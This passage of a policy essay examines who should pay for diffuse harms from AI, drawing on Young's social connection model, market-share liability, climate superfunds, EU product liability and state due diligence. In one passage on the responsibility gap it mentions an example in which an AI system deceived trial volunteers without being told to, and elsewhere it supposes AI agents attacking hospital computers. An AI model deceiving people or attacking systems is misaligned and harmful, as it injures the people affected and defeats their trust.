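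Young disagrees with David Miller, who thinks duties of social justice hold only within a nation-state. People who rely on strangers abroad for their clothes are connected to them, and Young thinks this connection creates duties of justice before any shared government exists.

The victims also share the duty. Young does not blame garment workers, but they have the strongest interest in change and know things about the factories that outsiders do not. Where employers stop them from organising, they can act only if others publicise their complaints and support them.

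### Who should do more

Young's unfinished book *Responsibility for Justice*, published posthumously in 2011, gives four grounds for asking more of some people than of others. In Guljar's account, power is the capacity to influence the process that causes the harm, privilege is benefit from that process, interest is a stake in changing it, and collective ability is access to organisations through which people can act together. These grounds might apply to the Philippine example as follows.

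| | Power | Privilege | Interest | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American developer | Decides what to release and on what terms | Revenue from the service | Little, beyond its reputation | Can set standards with other developers |
| Investor in the developer | Can vote, but only a large holding counts for much | Dividends or a higher share price | Little | Can join other shareholders |
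| United States government | Can tax and regulate the developer | Tax revenue | Some, if American office workers face similar losses | Can negotiate treaties |
| American bank | Chooses its suppliers and how much notice to give | Lower costs | Little | Can act through a banking association |
| Dismissed agent in Manila | Almost none alone | None | The strongest | Can join a union, if there is one |

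Privilege resembles the beneficiary-pays principle, except that Young asks those who gain to work for change rather than give back their gains. Interest differs from the others because it gives more responsibility to the people who have lost most. This makes sense for deciding who should lead, since dismissed agents probably know better than a bank's executives whether retraining or six months' pay would help more. But a government could use it as an excuse to leave the unemployed to organise their own support.

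The grounds can also conflict, and Young offers no formula for ranking them. The retired teacher in Ohio whose pension fund owns bank shares has some privilege and almost no power, while an official who drafts trade rules may have the reverse.

### Applications to AI

Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, apply the model to biased medical AI. They think liability is hard to establish because so many people and technologies contribute to a system, and even its engineers may not fully understand how it works. Bias can also begin before anyone writes code. In the United States, research funding per patient is 3.4 times as high for cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, as for sickle cell anaemia, which mostly affects Black people and is about as severe. Developers also need digital health records, which are more common in rich countries,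 and the availability of these records influences which diseases they work on.

Their main addition is to tie the shared duty to particular decisions. They divide development into choosing a problem, collecting data, building and testing the model, and using and monitoring it, and they recommend actions at each stage. For example, knee pain is worse among Black and poorer patients than doctors' readings of X-rays would predict. Researchers trained a system on the pain that patients reported instead of on doctors' diagnoses, and it explained much more of the difference. An engineering team can make a choice like that by itself, but hospitals and funders also have to act, because the team cannot train a model on patients whom no hospital has recorded.

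Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, separate the duty to act from blame. If you accidentally spill water on someone's laptop, they argue, you are not to blame but should still pay for the repair. Likewise, people can have a duty to correct an injustice they helped produce through no fault of their own. The example does not fully support this claim, because everyone knows who spilled the water and what the repair costs, which makes the case closer to strict liability than to Young's model. They are more convincing when they argue that the model needs a theory of justice, since explaining how a structure works does not show that it is unjust. For them, justice requires that those who exercise power can justify it to the people subject to it.

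In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) treats justification as part of responsibility. Responsible people choose actions they could justify to everyone affected, and give their reasons if anyone asks. Others can ask on behalf of those affected, which matters for children. Buddeberg also draws on the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that people are jointly responsible for discovering problems, discussing them and making sure someone is assigned to solve them.

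Buddeberg's addition to Young is useful because slow harms can go unnoticed for years. Nobody at the bank, the developer or the Singaporean firm has the job of tracking how many fewer agents Philippine call centres hire. On Buddeberg's view, all three would share a duty to make sure that someone tracks this.

Buddeberg also compares AI's data workers with the garment workers in Young's example. Both groups work long hours for low pay and are easily replaced. But few users of AI know that the data workers exist, and users cannot avoid AI as easily as shoppers can avoid cheap clothes. Buddeberg therefore looks to cross-border unions, supported by public pressure and regulation. Buddeberg acknowledges that some of the companies that ought to justify themselves control the platforms where people would debate them, but argues that the duty to fight injustice does not depend mainly on the chance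 of success.

### Whether the duty is too vague

Barry and Ferracioli (2013), in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, object that Young never defines what it means to "contribute" to an injustice. It could mean taking part in a process that would have caused the harm anyway, or being one of the causes in the loose sense that Porter and colleagues use. The choice between these meanings could determine whether the model includes a customer who phones the bank once a year.

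Barry and Ferracioli also think that Young gave up on liability too soon. Young assumed that people are liable only if the harm would have been absent or smaller without them, but the law often does not require this. If Alice and Helen each light a fire big enough to burn down Tony's house, and the fires join and destroy it, both are liable. Similarly, a factory owner's guilt does not excuse a retailer whose demands for lower prices kept conditions bad. Barry and Ferracioli would extend liability to everyone who helps to sustain unjust rules and could learn about reforms and support them without great sacrifice. This would include most of the people Young had in mind, but it would not make their duties much clearer, because someone still has to judge what counts as a great sacrifice.

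Guljar attributes to them the broader complaint that the model gives individuals too little guidance, and replies that an exact list of duties is not possible for this kind of problem. The four grounds at least give people factors to consider. A shopper may have little power alone but belong to a union, and should let the exploited workers decide what kind of support they want. This advice is reasonable for a shopper but much too loose for a frontier developer, which could claim to have done its share after funding one university seminar on the future of work.

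The vagueness matters less once somebody turns the duty into rules. The bank would know exactly what to do if a law required companies to give six months' notice before ending a large outsourcing contract. Under Young's model, the other participants would have a duty to help get that law passed.

### Blame for past failures

Suppose the developer, the bank and both governments do nothing for ten years. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, argues that people who let the time for action pass are guilty of failing in their responsibility. According to Guljar, Nussbaum also worries that people will have too little motive to act if nobody can blame them afterwards.

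Barry and Ferracioli also object that the view is unfair. If duties depend on present capacity, a country that wasted its money on weapons will owe less than one that managed its economy well. The ability-to-pay principle has the same problem. Everyone also has a reason to delay if they expect that their past failures won't be held against them later.

Guljar replies that guilt often makes people defensive, and that Nussbaum's own work recommends compassion as a better motive. Organised pressure can also force companies to act whether or not anyone there feels guilty, as the anti-sweatshop movement did with powerful brands. Barry and Ferracioli use the same movement to defend blame, arguing that blaming firms such as Nike helped mobilise ordinary shoppers. Both views could be right if blaming companies works but blaming shoppers puts them off.

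These replies concern motivation and don't answer the fairness objection. A developer that ignored its duty for ten years should owe more than one that did its part. Young can allow for this because her model was meant to supplement liability, so failing to act could be a wrong for which the developer is liable. (Barry and Ferracioli would say that this concedes much of their case.) But it is fair to blame a firm for not doing its part only if it could have known what its part was, so the duty must be made less vague before this can answer Nussbaum.

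### What ordinary users owe

Lin and Chen count ordinary people among those responsible for AI bias, because they help sustain the system by using AI services and leaving the decisions to others. Firms could use this view to shift responsibility onto users. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue that public debate already puts too much of the burden on users. For example, after Sam Altman said that being polite to AI wastes computing resources, some people urged users to be less polite. ChatGPT tells users to check important information, though one study found that AI assistants misrepresented news content 45 per cent of the time. The companion app Replika warned users that its AI was not equipped to give advice, but had no effective system for checking their age.

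Maitra and colleagues do not excuse misuse, and they accept that courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited cases invented by AI. But they worry that public debate can only give attention to so much. They cite research on climate change that found talk of personal responsibility often crowds out talk of political change. If the same is true of AI, telling everyone that they share responsibility could reduce the pressure on firms and governments, even if everyone does share it.

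Young's own version is less open to this criticism than Lin and Chen's, because Young calls for political action and expects little from private boycotts. A customer of the American bank may have no way to reach it except the automated line, and hanging up would help nobody in Manila. But the customer could sign a union's petition or vote for a candidate who supports the notice law. This duty is modest, and there is little reason for it to grow with every call the customer makes.

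### Whether the model can produce a bill

Young did not intend the model to divide up costs. In the 2005 essay, she sees "no point" in seeking compensation from all contributors in proportion to what each contributed, because often nobody can trace the contributions and the harm is still going on.

The four grounds would make a poor formula for dividing compensation anyway. Suppose negotiators score every party from 0 to 3 on each ground, and the scores add up to 30. If the dismissed agents get 3 points for interest and none for anything else, they would owe 10 per cent of their own compensation. Leaving interest out would avoid this, but the other three grounds would mostly repeat the beneficiary-pays and ability-to-pay principles.

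Guljar comes closer to assigning payments by proposing "reparative obligations", under which powerful parties pay to reform the unjust systems they have gained from. Guljar would impose such a measure only if the party has power over the system and would otherwise keep an unearned advantage, and if the people affected want the measure and it helps them to organise. These conditions help to decide who should pay, but not how much.

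Guljar's examples do not supply an amount either. In a 2008 settlement, Bank of America agreed to payments that included $1.8 million for Washington State to help prevent foreclosures. But the settlement resolved claims of unfair lending, so it was closer to ordinary liability. Guljar's other example, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, relies on donor countries' pledges.

An agent who loses a job in March needs money for rent in April, and a campaign for better rules will not provide it. Young's model does not need to determine how much each party owes if another principle can. Governments could set the amounts by contribution, benefit or ability to pay. The model would still explain why people who owe nothing under that scheme, including the bank's customers, should help to get it adopted.

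## Can diffuse harm be traced to particular firms?

A government that wants to charge firms by contribution has to show that each firm contributed to the harm (attribution) and decide how much of the cost each should bear (apportionment). Courts usually use the "but for" test for attribution, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works well when one driver hits one pedestrian, but it can fail when several firms contribute to the same loss.

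### Where the usual test fails

Barry and Ferracioli's example of two fires shows one way the but-for test fails. Either fire alone would have destroyed Tony's house, so under the test neither Alice nor Helen caused the loss.

The test can also fail when every contribution is too small to matter alone. Suppose a call centre in Manila has 100 clients of equal size and can survive losing 40 of them but not 41. Sixty clients switch to automated services and the centre closes. Each of the 60 can say that the centre would have closed anyway, because the other 59 would still have left. The looser test that Porter and colleagues take from legal theory avoids this result. Any 41 of the departures would have been enough to close the centre, and in a group of 41 each departure is necessary, so under this test all 60 clients contributed. The looser test doesn't determine how much each should pay.

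Blame is similarly hard to assign. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the term "problem of many hands" for the difficulty of finding anyone responsible for a result when many officials contributed to the decision. A language model has at least as many contributors, including data workers, engineers, executives and the firms that adapt it.

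The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that there may be nobody to blame for what a learning machine does. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted, so it seems unfair to blame either. But the developer still decides whether to release a system whose behaviour it cannot predict. In Weil's drug-trial example, the system deceived volunteers without being told to, but somebody had chosen to let it recruit them. Matthias's argument is also mainly about blame, which strict liability does not require.

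### "A rival would have built it"

A developer can use the but-for test as a defence by arguing that a competitor would soon have sold the same system. Suppose a worker in Manila earned $6,000 a year and would have kept the job for five more years if nobody had automated it, so the total loss is $30,000. If a rival's product would have replaced the worker six months later, the developer caused only $3,000 of that loss under the but-for test. The rival owes nothing because it never sold the product, so the worker bears the other $27,000.

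A good reply is that the agent would have had a claim against the rival if the rival had replaced the agent wrongfully, so the defence uses one firm's hypothetical wrong to excuse another firm's actual one. The defence would also protect every firm in a close race, where careless releases are most likely. Courts have rejected a related excuse, that everyone else does the same. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Many tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo.

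The defence is stronger when the developer did nothing wrong and the only dispute is about how much difference it made. It also matters for prevention, because one developer's restraint may protect nobody if two others carry on. That is a reason to adopt rules that bind all three, not to excuse any of them.

### Three developers and a market share

Suppose three developers sell software that imitates voices. A has 50 per cent of the market, B has 30 per cent and C has 20 per cent. All three carelessly leave out a cheap safeguard, and criminals use the software to telephone 1,000 people and steal $10,000 from each. No one can tell from the recordings which product made them.

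Under the usual test, each victim must show that it is more likely than not that a particular developer's product was involved. The chance is exactly 50 per cent for A, which is not enough, and lower for B and C. The victims therefore recover nothing, although all three firms were careless and each call used software from one of them.

The California courts faced the same problem with DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of the daughters developed precancerous growths, or cancer that appeared at least ten years after exposure. By then they could not find out which of about 200 companies had made their mothers' pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered an earlier case in which two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man and nobody could tell whose shot hit him. Both hunters were liable unless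 they could clear themselves. The court thought it would be unfair to apply that rule unchanged to five companies out of 200, because the company that made a particular daughter's pills might not be among the five.

They decided instead that if a plaintiff sued the makers of a "substantial" share of the drug, each would owe the part of the damages that matched its share of the market. A company could escape by proving that it could not have made the pills, as one did by showing that it entered the market after the plaintiff's birth. Applied to the voice software, the rule gives these results:

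| | A pays | B pays | C pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | $0 | $0 | $0 | $10m |
| Usual test, if A had 51% of the market | $10m | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Market share | $5m | $3m | $2m | $0 |
| Market share, if C is bankrupt | $5m | $3m | $0 | $2m |

The second row applies only if a court would accept market share alone as proof, and many would not. In a court that did, one extra percentage point of sales would cost A $10 million, and B and C would still pay nothing.

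The dissenting judge in *Sindell* objected that a company might have to pay although it very probably had nothing to do with the plaintiff's injury. The majority answered that, over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had caused. That is true only if the products are equally dangerous. The companies all made DES to a single formula, but A's voice software might block attempts to imitate a stranger while C's allows them. A market-share rule would then overcharge A and undercharge C.

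The answer also assumes that each injury has one source, even if nobody can identify it. Each fraudulent call came from one product, but no single product closed the call centre in Manila. A market-share rule there would be a convention for dividing the damages, not an estimate of which firm caused which injury. American courts have applied such rules cautiously even to DES. In 1985 the Supreme Court of California held that a manufacturer with 10 per cent of national sales did not have a "substantial" share.

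### What climate science can now attribute

Climate scientists can estimate the effects of a single company's emissions, even when those emissions were a small part of the total. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, use a "leave-one-out" method. They simulate the world's temperature with all emissions, then again without one company's emissions, including those from the fuel its customers burned. From the difference, they estimate how much the company's emissions warmed the five hottest days of the year in each region. They then use the historical relationship between extreme heat and economic growth to estimate how much income each region lost.

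For Chevron, the first step gives about 0.025°C of the more than 1°C of warming by 2020, and the last gives about $2 trillion in losses from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020, with a 90 per cent range of $0.8 trillion to $3.6 trillion. Saudi Aramco's figure is about the same, ExxonMobil's is $1.9 trillion and BP's is $1.5 trillion. The 111 companies in the study together account for $28 trillion. The heaviest losses relative to income fall in the tropics, in countries that contributed least to the warming.

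The estimates are less certain for single events. Chevron's share of the losses from the 2010 Russian heatwave is estimated at $2.8 billion, but the 90 per cent range runs from a gain of $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion. The estimates also depend on the start date. A company responsible for 5 per cent of emissions caused $4.2 trillion of losses if counting begins in 1850, but $2.5 trillion if it begins in 1990. Callahan and Mankin leave the choice of start date to courts and legislators.

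In a later study, *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (2025), Yann Quilcaille and colleagues connected more companies to particular heatwaves. They examined 213 heatwaves and 180 producers of fossil fuels and cement, and found that even the smallest producer's emissions were enough to make possible 16 heatwaves that would have been virtually impossible in the pre-industrial climate.

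Despite these results, a firm can still argue that a rival would have sold the oil if it had not. Callahan and Mankin hold the rest of the economy constant, so in their simulation no other producer replaces Chevron's oil. In reality, others would probably have supplied some of it. The method therefore measures the effect of Chevron's emissions, not how the world would differ if Chevron had never existed. Measuring that effect is usually enough for dividing a bill, but it relies on a common unit, which AI harm lacks, and on well-understood physics.

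### The Vermont and New York laws

A "superfund" law avoids most of the difficulty with causation by charging companies a share of the total cost, without linking any of them to a particular flood. The name comes from a 1980 federal law on toxic waste. Vermont passed the first climate version in 2024. The Vermont General Assembly's *Climate Superfund Cost Recovery Program* applies to companies that extracted or refined fuel responsible for more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gas between 1995 and 2024. They are strictly liable, and the formula is:

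company's payment = cost to Vermont × (company's emissions ÷ total emissions)

The law also covers successor firms and adds a proportionate amount for any stake of 10 per cent or more in another producer. A refiner can ask for a reduction if the state has already charged another company for extracting the same oil.

New York passed a similar law the same year but fixed the total at $75 billion over 25 years and charged all of it to the companies above the threshold. This affects how much each company pays. Suppose that climate damage costs a state $1 billion, that companies above the threshold produced 60 per cent of emissions, and that one of them produced 2 per cent. If each company's share is calculated from everyone's emissions, as Vermont's wording suggests, that company pays $20 million and the state has to find $400 million elsewhere. If the large companies share the whole bill, as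 in New York, the same company pays about $33 million, partly for smaller firms' emissions.

Two federal judges ruled against New York's law, on 31 August and 23 September 2026, and the state appealed on 23 October, according to Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions* (2026). Both judges held that the federal Clean Air Act did not allow a state to charge companies for emissions around the world, and that charging foreign producers would interfere with foreign policy. Neither found that tracing was impossible. Mondaq's *U.S. District Court Strikes New York Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026) notes that the August ruling did not decide several other objections, including that the law violated due process.

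Vermont's law was still in force in the autumn while a court considered a challenge to it, according to Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued* (2026). Arguing against the law in March, a Justice Department lawyer told the court that nobody could trace a Vermont flood to oil extracted in Texas or Saudi Arabia, according to WTOP News' *Vermont defends its landmark climate superfund law against Trump administration lawsuit* (2026). Callahan and Mankin's figures only partly answer this objection, because they cover heat and not floods.

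The US Supreme Court may decide much of this in a case that the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, brought against ExxonMobil and Suncor. The court heard arguments on 5 October. A very broad ruling for the companies could also damage the superfund laws, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026). But one of the nine justices has withdrawn from the case, so a tie is possible and would let Boulder's case continue. Meanwhile, Mother Jones' *Judges keep striking down climate laws. Some states are fighting back* (2026) reports that legislators in Minnesota have introduced a superfund bill and that legislators in the states of Washington and Connecticut plan to do the same.

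### A superfund for AI

*Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) suggests that American states copy Vermont's law to recover the public costs of AI. If AI caused a meaningful part of a rise in cyberattacks, the developers would pay some of what the state spent on recovery. Companies that put many people out of work by adopting AI quickly, without putting comparable sums into the safety net, would help pay for benefits and retraining. Frazier would exempt firms that introduced AI gradually.

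The proposal has an advantage over market-share liability because a state could recover its costs without waiting for individual victims to sue. It would also cover firms that use AI, not only those that build it. The American banks in the Philippine example might therefore have to pay, though the money would cover an American state's costs, not those of the Philippines. The main ground on which New York lost would not apply directly, because AI has no equivalent of the Clean Air Act. Congress could create one by passing a law that overrides state law, and the foreign policy objection might return if a state billed a Chinese developer.

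Frazier thinks that dividing responsibility among firms may be easier than it looks, because a handful of popular models dominate the market and are likely to contribute to any widespread harm. This is the weakest part of the proposal. A hundred million people may use one model for homework and recipes while a few hundred criminals prefer an obscure model that refuses nothing. Charging firms by popularity would make the first model's developer pay for most of the damage from cyberattacks carried out with the second.

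It is also hard to identify which employers caused unemployment. Suppose one bank automates its calls, cuts its fees and keeps all its staff by moving them to other work. A second bank uses no AI, loses customers to the first and dismisses 500 people. A scheme that charged firms by the number of layoffs would bill the second bank, although the first bank's automation caused them. Frazier accepts that his scheme depends on a fair and accurate way of dividing the costs, and calls this "a big if". He would let other states watch how Vermont manages it, but Vermont is dividing climate costs, which it can do by counting each company's tonnes of emissions.

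### What to count instead of tonnes

The obvious candidates for an AI measure are the computing power used in training, the amount of use, revenue, and reported incidents, and they can give very different answers. Suppose that A, B and C now sell general-purpose models. C trained its model partly on the outputs of A's model and published its own for anyone to download. B investigates every complaint and reports what it finds.

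| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| Recorded use | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Revenue | 65% | 30% | 5% |
| Reported incidents | 20% | 70% | 10% |

On a $100 million bill, B would pay between $30 million and $70 million depending on the measure, and C between $5 million and $20 million.

Training compute is an attractive measure because regulators already use it. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But that rule is meant only to identify models that need closer attention, not to measure damage. C's model can do nearly as much harm as A's with a fraction of the training compute.

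Use is closer to the harm, but it includes harmless uses as well as harmful ones. Recorded use also leaves out the copies of C's model that run on other people's machines. Revenue is easy to audit but can fall as the harm grows. If competition cuts the price of an automated call from $1 to 10 cents and the number of calls rises fivefold, revenue halves while far more human agents lose their work.

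Incident reports come closest to recording actual harm. They work for a false diagnosis or a stolen password, but ten years of reduced hiring produces no incident to report. Charging firms for each report would also punish those that report honestly. A state could reduce that problem by charging more for incidents that outsiders discover than for those that firms disclose themselves.

The best measure probably differs for each harm. For automated calls, it might be the hours of paid work that a system handles in occupations where employment is falling. No firm publishes that figure, and a developer may not know it, because only the bank or the Singaporean firm sees which jobs the calls used to support.

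### From the chipmaker to the user

Several firms also contribute at different points in the same supply chain. In the Philippine example, the chain starts with a chipmaker that sells processors to the developer. Charging each seller on its full revenue would count the same call several times. If the bank pays $1 for a call, of which the Singaporean firm passes 30 cents to the developer and the developer spends 10 cents on chips, the three have revenue of $1.40 from a service worth $1. Counting only what each one adds gives 70 cents, 20 cents and 10 cents. (Vermont's reduction for refiners addresses the same problem with oil.)

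That division avoids double counting, but it does not show who could have prevented the harm. The chipmaker contributes to nearly everything AI does, but it can seldom tell one use from another and cannot correct a model, though it can refuse a customer. The developer chooses the training, tests and safeguards. The deployer, the organization that puts the model to use, knows the setting, so a hospital is better placed than the developer to notice that a chatbot gives its patients bad advice. Users control what they ask for and what they do with the answer.

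Developers often argue that users should be held responsible for misuse. Frazier replies that car makers must pay for defective cars, and that developers who can't build a model that resists serious misuse should not release one. Taken literally, this would rule out almost any general-purpose tool, since a determined criminal can misuse even a spreadsheet. Kierans and colleagues give a more useful precedent from nuclear power, where operators are liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators failed to take adequate security measures. By that standard, the developers of the voice software would share liability with the criminals because they left out a cheap safeguard, but they would not be liable if criminals had defeated an adequate one.

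Openly released models make harm harder to trace to particular firms. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), it cannot see who uses the copies, and it cannot fix or recall them. Others can also remove the safeguards. Publication is therefore the developer's last real chance to prevent harm. If its own tests showed that the safeguards could be removed in an afternoon, the developer should not be excused because someone else removed them. But a firm that takes an open model and sells it as a medical adviser has made a new decision, and should normally bear most of the cost if the advice is bad.

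### European and American liability rules

The European Union wrote part of this division into law in its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024. The directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. If a hospital's chatbot harms a patient because a model built into it is defective, the patient can claim the full amount from either the chatbot's manufacturer or the model's developer, and the two can then settle their shares. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as its manufacturer.

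Open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteer who wrote it, is liable for the software's defects.

The directive also eases the burden of proof. A court must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This helps a patient who cannot inspect a neural network. It would help the fraud victims less, because they know what kind of product injured them but not which firm made it.

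Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. Suppose a chatbot goes on sale in January 2027 and gives a patient bad advice in 2030, but the resulting illness appears only in 2040. The ten-year limit would have ended the claim in January 2037. Under the 25-year limit, a patient who learned the cause in 2040 could sue until 2043.

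The longer limit would help some people whom AI harms in childhood, but only if the harm is a personal injury. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property and data. It does not cover lost wages alone, so even a call-centre agent in Lisbon could not use it to claim for losing a job to an AI product.

Models that cause harm before anyone sells them may also fall outside the directive, because it applies to products on the market or in service. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the European debate about who is responsible for harm, including harm during testing. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue over careless conduct, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of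 the European Parliament, is among those now discussing a replacement.

The United States has no federal equivalent. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This would fit the identity-theft case that Weil uses to explain the Rhode Island bill, but it fits the Philippine case poorly because the system did what its buyers intended. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

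### Evidence that would settle the question

For harms such as fraud or bad medical advice, better records could identify the firm whose product was involved in most cases. Developers could put a hidden signature in synthetic voices, and deployers could log which model produced each answer. If investigators could then match nine in ten fraudulent calls to a product, courts would have little need to divide liability by market share. Tracing would remain difficult if criminals could easily remove the signatures or mostly used downloaded models.

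Lost work needs a different kind of evidence, because even a perfect log would show only which model answered a call, not who would have answered it otherwise. The most informative event would be one developer's sudden withdrawal. Suppose that A, B and C handle 10 million automated calls a month in a country, and that A, which handles half of them, withdraws for a year after a dispute with the regulator. If human agents take over most of A's 5 million calls, A's product was making a large difference. If B and C take over 4.5 million and human agents only 500,000, A was replacing people on just 5 per cent of all 10 million calls, despite its 50 per cent market share. The rival's defence would then be largely true for A alone. A short outage would be less informative, since a bank can neither hire agents nor change suppliers in a weekend.

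Researchers would also need to know how hiring changed without any of the three developers, perhaps by comparing countries or industries that adopted automated calls at different times. If hiring fell clearly faster where the service arrived earlier, they could attribute the loss to the three developers and their customers as a group, even if they could not separate A's effect from B's. Governments would then have to choose a rule for dividing the cost among them. If hiring fell just as fast where nobody had bought the service, there would be no loss to attribute to the group.

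## When should a country answer for its companies?

Victims abroad may prove that a developer caused their loss and still not be compensated. The developer may be bankrupt, or a court in its home country may refuse to enforce a foreign judgment. The victims' government could then ask the developer's government to pay, but it would have to explain why that country's taxpayers should pay for what a private firm did to people elsewhere.

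### Which government to charge

Governments give developers permits, subsidies and contracts, tax their profits, and can restrain them. A legislature in Manila cannot require safety tests in San Francisco, so people in the Philippines depend on American regulators whom they did not elect. If those regulators know about a danger and do nothing, the United States shares responsibility with the firm under the contributor-pays principle.

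The usual objection to making a country pay is that its citizens did not choose the harm. An American who campaigned for stricter rules would pay the same taxes as one who campaigned against them, and Chinese citizens have had no free vote on the rules. Defenders can answer that taxpayers already cover court judgments against their governments, whomever they voted for, and that a government can recover money from the firm. If the United States paid the Philippines $100 million and recovered $70 million from the developer, taxpayers would bear only the $30 million that the developer could not pay. That seems a fair price for letting an underinsured firm operate, at least in a democracy.

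Deciding which government to charge is harder. Suppose an American developer trains a model at a data centre in Norway. American and British clients use it to replace call-centre work in the Philippines, and the American clients account for four-fifths of the loss. A Kenyan hospital chain uses the same model for medical advice, some of which is dangerously wrong. The call-centre loss and the medical harm each come to $100 million.

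| Who pays | Lost work in the Philippines | Bad medical advice in Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's home | United States $100m | United States $100m |
| The place of training | Norway $100m | Norway $100m |
| The place of use | United States $80m, Britain $20m | Kenya $100m |

Charging Norway is the least convincing choice, because it may have supplied little more than land and electricity, and may not have known which model the data centre was training. Charging the place of use makes some sense for lost work, since the buyers' governments could require notice or impose a levy. But it would make Kenya compensate its own patients for a defect in a foreign model. (A Kenyan regulator that never checked the chatbot might still deserve part of the bill.)

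The developer's home government is usually best placed to demand tests before release, which is a good reason to hold that government responsible for defects in the model. But a developer can move its headquarters to a country with laxer rules. A treaty could discourage this by assigning responsibility to the country where the developer had most of its research staff when it trained the model.

### From private conduct to a state's own failure

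International law normally holds a state responsible only for its own conduct. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out when a company's conduct counts as the state's. It does if the company exercises governmental powers that the law has given it, if it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. A firm with legal authority to decide asylum claims would probably meet the first condition, even if it left the decisions to an AI system. The developer in the Philippine example meets none of them. Taxing, subsidising or owning a firm is not enough, so the public fund in the Sanders bill could own half of every American developer without making the United States responsible for what they do.

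A state can break the law by failing to control a private firm. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. Canada agreed to arbitration and paid compensation. In 1941 the tribunal ruled that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is "clear and convincing" evidence of the injury.

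In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, stated a broader rule that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed sailors. Nobody proved that Albania had laid the mines, but the Court concluded that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) draws two conditions from such cases. The state must know about the risk or be able to anticipate it, and it must have some power over the source.

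The legal standard is due diligence, a duty to take reasonable care. A state that passes sensible laws and enforces them has met it even if harm still occurs. Suppose an American developer's AI agents are attacking hospital computers in Kenya. The United States has probably failed in its duty if Kenya reports the attacks and the US government ignores the report, but probably not if nobody in the government could have known about them.

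It is less clear how hard a government has to look for harm. In 2021 a UN group of experts on computer security said a state has knowledge of an attack if it is aware of it or another state has notified it in good faith. The group did not expect states to monitor everything on their networks. UNIDIR reports that governments still disagree about whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace. The International Law Commission began a general study of due diligence in 2025, and its rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, produced a first report in April 2026.

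Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that states "arguably" owe this kind of care over AI agents that firms develop or deploy on their territory. It also notes that states usually answer only for foreseeable harm, while agents can behave unpredictably. Unpredictability should become a weaker defence as incidents accumulate, because a government that may not foresee an attack on a particular hospital can still foresee that an agent with internet access and poor safeguards will attack something.

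### The climate opinion of July 2025

The International Court of Justice applied these rules to a much more diffuse harm in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. (Advisory opinions carry great authority but do not bind states.) According to the text the United Nations circulated, the duty to prevent harm applies even when many states and private actors cause it together and nobody can easily identify one state's share. The Court rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct cases, like the fumes from Trail, and not a global process with millions of sources.

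The Court also explained that a state can be responsible even though companies produce most of the emissions, because the wrongful act is the state's own failure to regulate those companies with due diligence. Nobody has to show that the companies' conduct is attributable to the state. Granting exploration licences or subsidising fossil fuels may be part of such a failure. Chatham House's *The ICJ’s climate ruling* (2025) notes that the opinion creates no direct obligations for companies.

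The Court called the standard of care for climate change "stringent" because the science is clear and the danger is grave. States need laws, enforcement and risk assessments, and should notify and consult other states where appropriate. They must not wait for full scientific certainty before acting. A state that lacks the money or expertise to act on the science might not be in breach, but it must still do what it can.

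A state can breach this duty without causing any identifiable damage, and other states can then demand that it stop. To get compensation, an injured state has to show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its loss. The Court said that this causal link can be proved for climate change, but that courts should not presume it. Tuvalu, for example, would need to connect its flooding to climate change and then show how much of the damage came from the breach. It could sue one responsible state without suing the others, though the Court left the question of how to divide compensation among them to later cases.

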